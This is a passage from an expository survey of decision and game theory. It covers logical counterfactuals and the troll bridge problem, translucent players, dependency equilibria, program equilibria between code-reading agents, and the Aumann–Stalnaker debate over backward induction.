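
The agent does not cross, although PA is consistent and the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. He does not blame it for staying, since it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that PA is consistent.

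In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat traces the problem to step 2, an inference from the act back to the proof search that caused it. The inference is logically valid, but a causal theorist would call the result a backtracking counterfactual. Pearl's interventions prevent such inferences by ignoring the causal arrows that lead into the act. Logical implication has no equivalent operation, so it cannot by itself provide the counterfactuals that a decision needs.

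The error is more serious for an agent that uses probabilities. Suppose the agent gives probability zero to whatever its logic refutes, and follows a version of the chicken rule by crossing if its probability of crossing is zero. Otherwise it chooses the act with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. If the agent is 99 percent sure that this will not happen, the expected utility of crossing should be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But if PA proved that crossing yields −10, only the zero-probability rule could make the agent cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent again becomes certain that crossing yields −10, and it stays. It would stay even if an explosion yielded −0.000001 instead of −10. According to Demski, an agent that learns from experience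 might cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

Demski compares this with the smoking lesion. The proof-based agent, like an evidential agent, adds the act to what it knows and sees what follows, and it rejects the act as a symptom of something wrong with itself. One reader replied that the agent's reasoning seems sane, because if it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, and so it must be inconsistent. Demski answers that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before she can call it insane. If she starts by assuming that only an insane player would make the move, she may avoid a good move for that reason alone.

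### Counterfactuals that do not follow from the act

Demski later proposed a solution in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). He thinks an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, because otherwise someone could offer it a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But he thinks the agent should treat its counterfactuals as separate judgements, constrained only by a few rules of coherence, rather than calculate them from its conditional expectations. One rule is that if the agent takes an act, whatever it judged would happen must happen.

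Suppose that an agent at the troll's bridge has a conditional expectation and a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing. If the agent supposes that PA proves crossing yields −10, its conditional expectation falls to −10 under that supposition, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent may therefore still cross because crossing looks good. The troll would then leave the bridge alone, so the argument fails and the conditional expectation never actually falls.

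Demski has not yet developed this into a full theory. He needs rules that bring the two expectations together as the agent learns, without letting a proof about an act dictate the counterfactual. He illustrates the difficulty with a Newcomb problem whose prizes are 10 and 1. An agent may start out believing, as causal theorists do, that taking both boxes always pays 1 more. If it takes one box and gets 10, it concludes that taking both would have paid 11. It can keep this belief forever because it never observes the payoff of the act it did not take.

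Jessica Taylor has suggested two ways to avoid supposing that a program returns something it does not. On the first, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before deciding, the agent does not know what it will do, so it compares whatever conditionals it can establish. Once it knows its act, the conditionals about the alternatives become trivially true. Agents with different knowledge may therefore disagree about whether an act was good, and spurious proofs remain possible. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* objects that this view seems to keep the rule of adding the act to what one knows, the rule that fails at the troll's bridge.

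Taylor later preferred the view that an agent's source code depends on its policy. Suppose a robot reads its code, takes the left path and asks what would have happened if it had gone right. On this view, it would have had different code and read that instead. As with Kocurek's "whichever algorithm I run", the counterfactual involves nothing impossible. A proof that the actual code goes left implies nothing about a robot with different code, so spurious proofs do no harm and the robot does not need a chicken rule.

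However, the robot must then judge what else would be different in a world where it had other code. Suppose it has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. It might conclude that a robot that goes right despite this experience is most likely in a world where going right usually yields 100. The actual robot would then go right and get 5. Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine payoff-maximising code choosing the smaller payoff. But she has not settled how the imagined code should differ from the actual code, and a troll could punish an agent for some of the possible differences.

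## Best response in games when a deviation can change what others do

The standard definition of a best response holds the other players' strategies fixed when a player considers a switch. Capraro and Halpern revise it so that the player can expect the others to react to the switch.

Suppose that she intends to use strategy s. Let μ_s(t) be the probability she gives to the others using the combination t if she goes through with it, and μ_s→s′(t) the probability she gives to t if she switches to s′. Her strategy s is a best response if, for every alternative s′,

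Σ μ_s(t) · u(s, t) ≥ Σ μ_s→s′(t) · u(s′, t)

where both sums run over all the combinations t, and u is her payoff. The standard definition is the special case in which μ_s→s′ equals μ_s for every s′, so that switching changes nothing except her own strategy.

Under the revised definition, a player's beliefs depend on the strategy she starts from as well as the one she is considering. Two different strategies can therefore each be a best response for a player who already intends to play it. For example, a player who intends to cooperate may fear that the other player would notice a change of plan, while one who intends to defect may think that the other player will defect anyway.

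### Two firms and a leak

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) gives the example of two firms that can each sue the other or cooperate. A firm gains a small amount r by suing and loses a larger amount p if it is sued.

| | Other firm cooperates | Other firm sues |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | −p |
| Sue | r | r − p |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because suing pays r more whatever the other firm does. But each firm has to discuss its plan with its board, and the plan leaks with probability e. A firm that learns it is about to be sued will sue as well.

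Suppose a firm intends to cooperate and is sure that the other firm does too. Cooperating is worth 0. Suing is worth r if the plan stays secret and r − p if it leaks. If a leak has probability e, suing is worth r − pe on average, so cooperating is better when pe exceeds r. With r = 1, p = 20 and e = 0.1, suing is worth 1 − 2 = −1. Under the standard definition, which leaves out the leak, it is worth 1. With these values of r and p, cooperating is the best response whenever the probability of a leak exceeds 5 percent.

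A causal decision theorist can accept this, since the firm's plan causes the leak and the leak causes the retaliation. She might object that the table is incomplete and should include the leak as a further move. Halpern and Pass considered modelling it that way, but they would have had to specify how likely each leak is and how each firm responds to it. A response could also leak, so there would be no limit to the length of a strategy. It is also unclear what it means to intend an act that one may revise after hearing a rumour. Instead, they put the reaction into the players' counterfactual beliefs and left the original table unchanged.

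### States, beliefs and closest states

In Halpern and Pass's model, a state of the world specifies each player's strategy and beliefs. A player's beliefs are a probability distribution over states, and she is certain of her own strategy and beliefs. A closest-state function takes a state, a player and a strategy, and returns the state that would result if the player switched to that strategy. If she is already using it, the function returns the original state. Otherwise, the other players' strategies and beliefs may differ in any way from those in the original state. If her switch would set off a chain of reactions, the function returns the state in which the chain ends.

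A player evaluates a switch by imaging on the new strategy, which means moving the probability of each state to the closest state in which she uses that strategy. Each state has only one such closest state, so the states themselves must specify whether a change of plan would leak. The firm gives probability 0.9 to a state in which its rival would not hear of a change of plan, and 0.1 to one in which the rival would. If the firm switches to suing, its payoff is 1 in the first case and 1 − 20 = −19 in the second. The average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1, as before.

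Halpern and Pass call players translucent when they may believe that others would react to a switch in strategy, and opaque when they believe that nobody would. In their model, the reaction can have any source. A closest-state function could represent a leak, a guilty expression, or a twin who goes through the same reasoning.

### What common belief in rationality rules out

If opaque players are all rational, all believe that they are all rational, and so on without end, the strategies they can play are the rationalizable ones. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players that assigns positive probability only to rationalizable strategies.

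Translucent players need a stronger assumption, because each must predict how the others would react if she switched strategies. Under common counterfactual belief in rationality, every player is rational and believes that the others are rational and would stay rational even if she switched. Each also believes that the others believe the same, and so on. A player need not believe that her own switch would be rational.

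Halpern and Pass prove that the consequences depend on the closest-state function:

- If every switch is a unilateral deviation, the possible strategies are exactly the rationalizable ones.
- If the closest-state function is unrestricted, they are exactly those that survive the repeated removal of minimax-dominated strategies.

A strategy is minimax-dominated if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. No belief could justify using such a strategy, but any other strategy can be justified, because a player may believe that the others are doing whatever is best for her now and would do whatever is worst for her if she switched.

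In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays $1,000 more against any fixed belief about the twin, so with unilateral deviations only defection is rationalizable. With unrestricted counterfactuals, cooperation is also rationalizable, because it can pay $1,000,000 while defection can pay as little as $1,000. Defection remains rationalizable for a similar reason. The theorem therefore allows cooperation, but recommending it requires a further argument that a player should expect her twin's choice to change with hers.

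If the players also know which strategies the others are using, fewer combinations remain. Each player must then get at least as much as she could guarantee herself with the surviving strategies. A player who cooperates while knowing that the other defects gets nothing, although defecting would guarantee her $1,000. So either both players cooperate or both defect.

In some games, removing minimax-dominated strategies leaves a single outcome. Suppose two players each announce a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 yields at most 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so no rational player announces 1. Once both have ruled out 1, announcing 2 yields at most 2, and anything higher yields at least 2.5. Repeating the argument removes every number except 10. Both players therefore announce 10 whatever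 they believe about each other's reactions, as long as they expect those reactions to be rational.

### Cooperation in experiments

Capraro and Halpern use translucency to explain why many people cooperate with anonymous strangers in games they play only once. They describe a player who intends to cooperate and thinks each of the others will cooperate with probability β. If she switched to defecting, each of the others would notice with probability α and defect too.

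In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means paying a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Cooperating is worth βb − c to her. Defecting lowers the chance that the other player cooperates to (1 − α)β, so it is worth (1 − α)βb. Cooperation is a best response when

αβb ≥ c

The two firms' condition has the same form, with the cost of being sued replacing b and the gain from suing replacing c. A firm that is not certain that its rival will cooperate also has to multiply pe by β.

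They check the model against six regularities that other researchers had found in four games.

| Game | Rules | People cooperate more when |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player may pay c to give the other b | b is larger and c is smaller |
| Public goods | Each player has $1 and may put some of it in a pool, where each dollar pays ρ dollars to every player (ρ is less than 1) | ρ is larger; there are more players |
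| Traveler's dilemma | Two people claim an amount from L to H and both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and minus an equal penalty for the higher | the bonus is smaller |
| Bertrand competition | Firms set prices from L to H, and the cheapest makes the sale or shares it if there is a tie | there are fewer firms; L is lower |

Cooperating means contributing the whole dollar, claiming H or charging H. Standard game theory predicts that nobody will cooperate, because everyone defects in each game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others by the standard definition.

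The model explains why having more players encourages cooperation in the public goods game but discourages it in Bertrand competition. In the public goods game with N players, cooperation is a best response when αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. The left side is what a defector expects to lose because others notice and stop contributing, and it grows with N. If α is 0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.5, the condition holds with 11 or more players. In Bertrand competition, a firm that charges H sells only if every other firm charges H too. This has probability β^(N−1), so charging H is worth β^(N−1) · H/N. Charging L is worth at least L/N, so cooperation requires β^(N−1) ≥ L/H. If β is 0.8 and L is a fifth of H, no firm will cooperate with nine or more firms in the market.

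These conditions predict the direction of each effect but not its size. Capraro and Halpern assume that the population contains people with every combination of α and β, so that more people cooperate when the condition is easier to meet. They have not measured α and leave that to future work.

They compare their explanation with several rivals. One is quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but choose better-paying acts more often. Defecting always pays more in the prisoner's dilemma, so this theory implies that fewer than half of players will cooperate. But close to 80 percent cooperated in an experiment where b was ten times c. Another rival explanation is that people dislike unequal payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt's version makes no clear prediction about the effect of group size in the public goods game. Bolton and Ockenfels's version implies that people would burn a dollar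 rather than give it to a stranger, because burning it keeps everyone equal, but over 90 percent in one experiment preferred to give it away.

Charness and Rabin's theory predicts all six regularities, so it does as well as translucency. It assumes that players care about their own payoff, the total payoff and the payoff of whoever is worst off. Capraro and Halpern distinguish the two theories with a game in which a player decides who gains an amount of money and who loses the same amount. Charness and Rabin's players would keep the gain or be indifferent, but about one person in six strictly prefers to give it away. Capraro and Halpern suppose that these people expect their acquaintances to find out and approve. This explanation requires players to value approval, whereas the original model needed only money and beliefs. Capraro and Halpern expect that several explanations are partly right.

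Translucency also fits an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 90 percent of players defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63 percent did when they didn't know it. A player who knows the other's choice has no reason to fear that it will change, so she defects. But an evidential agent would behave the same way, since her own act is evidence about the other player's choice only while she is unsure of it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people expect a reaction or treat their own choice as a sign of what others will do.

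A more basic difficulty is that players in these experiments usually sit at computers and never meet, so nobody can detect a change of plan. Capraro and Halpern reply that people bring beliefs from everyday life, where others often notice such changes. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that people give more and litter less when they see a picture of watching eyes. On this account, cooperating is a good response to a belief that is probably false in the laboratory.

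Players' beliefs about how often others cooperate can still be accurate. In the appendix to their longer paper, Capraro and Halpern define a translucent equilibrium, in which these beliefs are correct and everyone plays a best response under the revised definition. If b is ten times c and everyone's α is 0.2, cooperation can persist in the prisoner's dilemma as long as at least half the population cooperates.

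### Dependency equilibria

Wolfgang Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) starts from a joint probability distribution over both players' acts, which may be correlated in any way. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act that a player takes with positive probability maximizes that player's expected utility, where each act's expected utility is calculated conditional on that act. Each player therefore follows Jeffrey's evidential rule, using conditional probabilities from the joint distribution.

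Spohn's prisoner's dilemma pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Here is one of its dependency equilibria:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Ann defects | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob does too with probability 0.75, so cooperating is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.25, so defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. The two acts are equally good for Ann, and the same holds for Bob. Spohn finds a family of such equilibria, in which each player cooperates with some probability x and has an expected utility of 1 + x. They range from both players always defecting (x = 0) to both always cooperating (x = 1).

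The economist Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium also allows dependence between the players, but it cannot support cooperation here. A random device picks a combination of acts, and each player learns only her own part. A player who considers deviating holds the other player's part fixed. Defecting is then better whatever her own part is, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect.

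When both players always cooperate, defection has probability zero, so its conditional expected utility is undefined. Spohn treats this case as a limit of distributions that give every act a positive probability. As x approaches 1 in his family, the value of defecting approaches 2, which is no better than cooperating, so joint cooperation qualifies. But he requires only that some sequence of distributions gives this result. In other sequences, the rare defector usually meets a cooperator and gets nearly 3. His definition does not determine which sequence describes what a player should believe about an act she never takes. *Dependency equilibria* (2024), a later mathematical study, proposes two alternative definitions for such boundary cases.

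Dependence can also hurt the players. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In one dependency equilibrium they always go to different concerts. Each expects the other to be at whichever concert she does not attend, so both choices are worth nothing to her and she cannot do better by switching.

Spohn set the idea aside for years because it looked like "causal nonsense", since the dependence seems circular if Ann's choice depends on Bob's and Bob's depends on Ann's. He now replies that two correlated events may have a common cause. An agent's decision situation, meaning her beliefs, desires and view of the problem, causes her act, and something may have caused both players' situations together. They can maintain this entanglement and cooperate, or break it and defect. Spohn only sketches this defence, and a causal theorist could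 object that Ann gains by breaking the entanglement if she can do so without affecting Bob.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends the concept to players who are unsure what type of player they face. In one of its examples, a player gets 3 from her own act and another 3 if the other player is of her type. The probability of that is one half, so she expects 4.5. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* relates the concept to the equilibria of learning agents by treating a draw from Spohn's joint distribution as a message that recommends an act to each player.

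### Superrationality and perfect prediction

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave an argument for cooperation that uses no probabilities. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the right answer to a problem, all ideal reasoners facing it will reach the same answer. In a symmetric game, where the players have the same options and payoffs, they will all choose alike, so each should pick the act that is best if everyone picks it. Hofstadter called this superrationality. In Spohn's prisoner's dilemma, superrational players cooperate because each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

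As in the twins' case, Lewis would deny that if one player had reached a different answer, the other would have done so too. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, makes that counterfactual explicit and uses it to extend superrationality to asymmetric games. He assumes that in every possible world the players are rational and know which strategies they are all using. So if a player had chosen differently, the others would have known it and responded rationally, and her own choice would have been rational too.

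Fourny turns these assumptions into a procedure for games without ties. The first step is to find the highest payoff each player can guarantee herself. The second is to remove every outcome that gives any player less than her guarantee, since she would not knowingly go along with it. Both steps are then repeated on the outcomes that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees 1, which removes the two outcomes where one player gets 0. Cooperating now guarantees 2, which removes mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation.

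The procedure does not need symmetry, as another of his games shows. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee 5 by choosing F, and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing C. Only the outcomes (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) give both of them at least that much. If only these outcomes are possible, D guarantees the row player 6 and A guarantees the column player 8, so only (6, 8) remains. Both players prefer it to the game's Nash equilibrium, (5, 6). On the standard definition of a best response, the row player should move from D to F to get 7. Fourny's players rule this out because the column player would have foreseen the move, which leaves her with 0, and would not have chosen A.

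Fourny proves that at most one outcome can survive, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. He tried 12 million games with three strategies for each player, and an outcome survived in about 9 million of them.

Fourny's assumptions are stronger than Halpern and Pass's, whose players need not think that their own deviations would be rational. They also bring back the problem of counterpossibles, because once the procedure has removed every other outcome, a player must compare her choice with alternatives that the assumptions rule out. Fourny uses impossible worlds for these comparisons. He adds that real players need only believe that the others can predict them. People who think they are predictable may therefore cooperate, whether or not they are right.

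### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a setting in which cooperation is a best response by the standard definition. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an act. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

If two players each submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, each gets 2 with Spohn's payoffs. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so she gets at most 1. When she considers a switch, she holds the other player's program fixed, but not the act it returns. A causal theorist can accept this because submitting a different program changes the text that the other program reads, whereas twins in separate rooms cannot affect each other's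 choices.

Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself. Halpern and Pass point out that this includes outcomes their theorem excludes, because a program can carry out a threat that no rational player would. In the number game, each player could submit a program that announces 2 if the other program's text matches its own and 1 if it does not. Anyone who submitted a different program would get at most 1.5, so both players settle for 2. But announcing 1 is never rational, and players who expected only rational reactions would announce 10.

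Comparing texts is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect against it, even though the two programs still behave the same way. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* avoid this by searching for a proof of what the opponent will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a version called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which cooperates if it finds a proof within a fixed length limit that its opponent cooperates with it.

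Two such programs might seem bound to defect, since each waits for proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem gives the opposite result. Let P be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates and therefore cooperates itself, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so both cooperate. (Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length, so they need a bounded version of the theorem, which the 2016 paper supplies.)

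If the proof system proves only truths, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player who switches to such a program gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2, so two copies of DupocBot form a program equilibrium. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give further examples of programs that look likely to defect against each other but cooperate, and of programs that look likely to cooperate but defect. They conclude that researchers still poorly understand even single games between such programs.

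Programs can also cooperate without proofs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two copies meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates without simulating further. Every program in the chain copies that act, so both players cooperate. Against this program, constant defection yields 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half. Oesterheld proves that the program also cooperates with proof-based programs, so the players need not agree in advance on which kind to submit.

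Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation an equilibrium but does not guarantee it, so the players still need to expect cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also best responses to each other, because neither player can get a payoff above 1 by submitting a different program.

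## Backward induction and moves that are never reached

When players take turns, each move is also evidence about the person who made it. A player who considers departing from her plan must therefore ask what the next player would conclude if she did. Game theorists have argued since the 1980s about what rational players would conclude, mostly using games with only a few moves.

### Solving a game from the end

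A game has perfect information if the players move one at a time and each sees every earlier move. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) studies a family of such games devised by Robert Rosenthal. In the three-move version, Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. At each move, the player can stop the game or continue.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | 2 | 1 |
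| Bob stops at the second move | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at the third move | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

Backward induction starts from the last move. At the third move, Ann would get 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she would stop. At the second move, Bob would get 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, since Ann would then stop, so he would stop too. Ann therefore expects 2 from stopping at the first move and 1 from continuing. She stops, although both players would have got more if the game had reached the third move.

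If no player gets the same payoff from two different endings, backward induction selects exactly one act at every move. The resulting strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing only their own strategy from any position onwards, including positions that play never reaches.

A strategy in such a game specifies an act for each of a player's moves, including those that the strategy keeps from being reached. Ann plans to stop at the first move and also at the third. Bob plans to stop at the second, but play never reaches it. Ann's reason for stopping at the first move still depends on what Bob would do at the second, because if he would continue, she could continue as well and get 4. His reason for planning to stop depends on what she would do at the third.

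### Aumann's theorem

The players' rationality is common knowledge if they are all rational, all know that they are, all know that they all know it, and so on. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Aumann proved that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information without ties, play reaches the backward-induction outcome.

As in Halpern and Pass's model, each state specifies everyone's strategy, and each player knows her own. A player knows whatever is true in all the states she considers possible. She is rational at a move if she does not know of another strategy that would give her more from that move onwards. Aumann's theorem assumes substantive rationality, which means that each player is rational at all her moves, including those she knows play will not reach.

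In the centipede game, Ann would stop at the third move whatever she knew about Bob. Bob knows she is rational, so he knows this and would stop at the second. Ann knows all of that, so she stops at the first.

Material rationality is a weaker requirement that covers only the moves that play actually reaches. Common knowledge of material rationality does not generally lead to the backward-induction outcome, but Aumann showed in 1998 that it does in the centipede game. Suppose play could reach the third move. Ann would stop there, so Bob would know at the second move that he would get 3 by continuing and 4 by stopping. Play therefore cannot get past the second move. If Ann continued at the first move, she would then know that Bob was about to stop and that she would get 1 instead of 2. So play cannot get past the first move either.

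This proof evaluates each choice by what the player knows when making it. At the start, Bob might be unsure whether Ann plans to continue and then stop, or to stop at once but continue if she somehow reached the third move. Under the second plan, continuing at his move would give him 6, so at the start he cannot rule out that continuing is better. Once Ann has continued, he knows that she has the first plan and that he should stop.

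### What a surprise tells Bob

Backward induction assumes that Bob expects a rational Ann to stop at the third move. But if the argument is right, a rational Ann never lets him move. In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Pacuit and Roy (2012) ask what Bob should think if he does get to move. Ann may doubt that he is rational or that he can predict what she will do at the third move, or she may have made a mistake. In each case, rationality was not common knowledge.

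Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny turned this into an objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) reconstructs. In a three-move centipede game, Ann will stop at the first move if both players are rational, each knows that the other is, and Ann knows that Bob knows that she is. If Bob also knows what Ann knows, he can work out that she will stop, so he cannot keep all this knowledge if he finds himself at the second move. Reny argued that rationality can be common knowledge at every position only in trivial games, where the backward induction path reaches every position.

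Aumann rejects the objection. His theorem concerns what the players know at the start, when Bob can have a plan for moving even if he knows he will never move. His models are consistent, but they evaluate that plan using what Bob knows at the start, not what he would know if he carried it out.

### Stalnaker's objection

Aumann stated his theorem in a round table at a 1998 conference. Robert Stalnaker then stated that common knowledge of substantive rationality does *not* imply the backward-induction solution. Joseph Halpern recalls that both had correct proofs and seemed to be using the same definitions. His paper *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2000) explains how both could be right.

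Stalnaker, who had helped to develop the closest-world account of counterfactuals, had already applied counterfactuals to games. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), he observed that a player who deliberates must consider how other people's alternative acts might change her own beliefs. Halpern devised a three-move game to illustrate the point. Ann, Bob and Ann again take turns, with these payoffs:

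| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | 2 | 2 |
| Bob stops at the second move | 1 | 1 |
| Ann stops at the third move | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

The players have identical interests, and backward induction gives each of them 3. Ann would continue at the third move, because 3 is more than 0. Bob would therefore continue at the second, and Ann at the first.

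Halpern's model has five states, four of which matter here. Ann always knows which state she is in.

| State | Ann's first move | Bob's move | Ann's third move | States Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | continue | 1 |
| 2 | continue | stop | continue | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | continue | stop | stop | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | continue | continue | continue | 4 |

Suppose that state 1 is actual. Ann stops at once, and both players know that Bob would have stopped at the second move and that Ann would have continued at the third. To decide whether these plans are rational, Stalnaker uses a function that takes a state and a move and returns the closest state in which play reaches that move. The function follows three rules:

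1. Play reaches the move in the state that the function returns.
2. If play already reaches the move, the function returns the original state.
3. Everyone's strategy from that move onwards stays the same.

The third rule fixes what the players would do but not what they would know. (Halpern and Pass's translucent players may change their strategies as well.) With this function, both players are rational at every move:

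- At the first move, Ann knows that Bob would stop. She gets 2 by stopping and would get 1 by continuing.
- If play reached the second move, the closest state would be state 2. Bob could not tell whether Ann would continue at the third move or stop, so continuing might bring him 3 or 0. He does not know that continuing is better than taking 1, so it is rational for him to stop.
- If play reached the third move, the closest state would be state 4, where Ann rationally takes 3 instead of 0.

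Both players know that they are in state 1, so their rationality is common knowledge, yet each gets 2 instead of 3.

At the start, Bob is sure that Ann will stop at the first move and that she would continue at the third. If she continued at the first move, he would learn that his first belief was wrong and might doubt the second. In both of the states he would then consider possible, Ann has already made a mistake, because she continued although she knew he would stop. Having given up a payoff of 2 for 1, she might also give up 3 for 0 at the third move. Ann knows that he would react this way, so she does best to stop at once.

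The model's standard for rationality is low, since Bob can stop if he has any doubt about Ann. If he maximised expected utility, he would stop only if he thought the chance of her taking 0 instead of 3 was more than two-thirds. Stalnaker's rules allow him to be that doubtful, but a single odd move would have to change his opinion of her drastically.

### Halpern's added condition

Halpern traces the disagreement to the counterfactual "if the player were to reach this move, she would be rational there," which is part of the definition of substantive rationality. Aumann evaluates Bob's plan using what Bob knows in state 1. Bob knows there that Ann would continue at the third move, so his plan to stop would get him 1 instead of 3. By Aumann's standard, Bob is irrational in state 1, so the example does not contradict the theorem. Stalnaker evaluates the same plan using what Bob would know in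 state 2.

Halpern then adds a fourth rule to Stalnaker's three. If a player would consider it possible, on reaching a move, that everyone has certain strategies for the rest of the game, she must already consider this possible in the original state. When a move surprises her, she can rule out some of the ways she thought the game might go from there, but she cannot add new ones. Pacuit and Roy present his proof that, with this rule, common knowledge of substantive rationality in Stalnaker's sense implies backward induction.

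The example breaks the fourth rule. In state 1, Bob is certain that Ann would continue at the third move. If he got to move, he would also consider state 3 possible, where she would stop.

Ann's only rational act at the third move is to continue, and this is common knowledge. Under the rule, Bob would have to remain certain of it if he reached the second move, so he would continue. Ann knows this, so she continues at the first move. The proof for longer games repeats this step from the last move back to the first.

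Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the converse rule also holds, so a surprise does not rule out any possibilities for the rest of the game either. A player who reaches an unexpected move then has the same beliefs about what will follow as she had at the start.

Halpern's result explains why the two theorems are compatible, but it does not show that a rational player must obey the fourth rule. The rule requires Bob to stay certain of one prediction about Ann when another has just failed. That might be reasonable if he thinks her hand slipped, but it is harder to defend if he thinks she misunderstands the game. Stalnaker (1998) concludes in *Belief revision in games* that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and her policy for revising them after a surprise.

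### Which beliefs should survive a surprise?

Later theorists have proposed policies that lead to backward induction. In *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, Clausing (2004) evaluates each choice by the beliefs the player holds when she reaches the move. He finds that true common belief in rationality before the game starts is not enough for backward induction, and adds a condition he calls "forward belief".

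In a related approach, the players have common knowledge of *future* rationality. Whatever has happened, they treat each position as the start of a new game and expect everyone to be rational from then on. Bob no longer has to explain how the game reached the second move, which avoids Bicchieri and Reny's objection. In Halpern's example, he would expect Ann to take 3 over 0, so he would continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this policy may be acceptable after one deviation but becomes less plausible when deviations are frequent or systematic. In a centipede game with a hundred moves, a player whose opponent had already continued twenty times would still expect her to stop at the next opportunity.

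Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) let players learn from earlier moves. A player strongly believes that the others are rational if she keeps believing it until she sees something that contradicts it. In Halpern's game, continuing does not contradict Ann's rationality, because she might expect Bob to continue too and hope to get 3. Bob therefore still believes that she is rational, and he continues. If the players are rational and have common strong belief in rationality, play reaches the backward-induction outcome.

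In Stalnaker's model, the closest-state function changes Ann's first move between state 1 and state 2 but leaves her knowing that Bob will stop, so her move is a mistake. Under strong belief, Bob instead looks for a reason that a rational Ann could have had for the move, much as a backtracking counterfactual changes the past to explain an act. His explanation would be wrong in state 2, but he couldn't tell.

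Strong belief does not always lead to the full backward induction strategies. Suppose that stopping at the first move gave each player 4 instead of 2. Ann could then never gain by continuing, so if she continued, Bob would have to conclude that she was irrational. He might then expect her to stop at the third move and so stop at the second himself, whereas backward induction has him continue. The outcome is the same, since Ann stops at the first move anyway, but only common knowledge of future rationality determines what Bob would do.

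Bob could also give up a different belief. In *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (Perea, 2004), players always believe that the others are carrying out optimal strategies. After a surprise, they make the smallest possible change to their beliefs about the others' preferences. If Ann continues in the centipede game, for example, Bob might decide that she would rather have him stop than stop herself. He has no reason to change his view of how she ranks the last two endings, so he still expects her to stop at the third move, and he stops at the second.

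Ken Binmore, whose 1987 paper had questioned backward induction, replied to Aumann that rational players need not follow their backward-induction strategies after a deviation. Binmore thought that most theorists had come to accept this. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), he accepts that a suitable new meaning of "knowledge" can justify Aumann's conclusion. If a surprising move can overturn knowledge, Bob's initial knowledge that Ann is rational does not determine what he would believe at the second move.

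## Should a decision respect logical dependence? The arguments and objections

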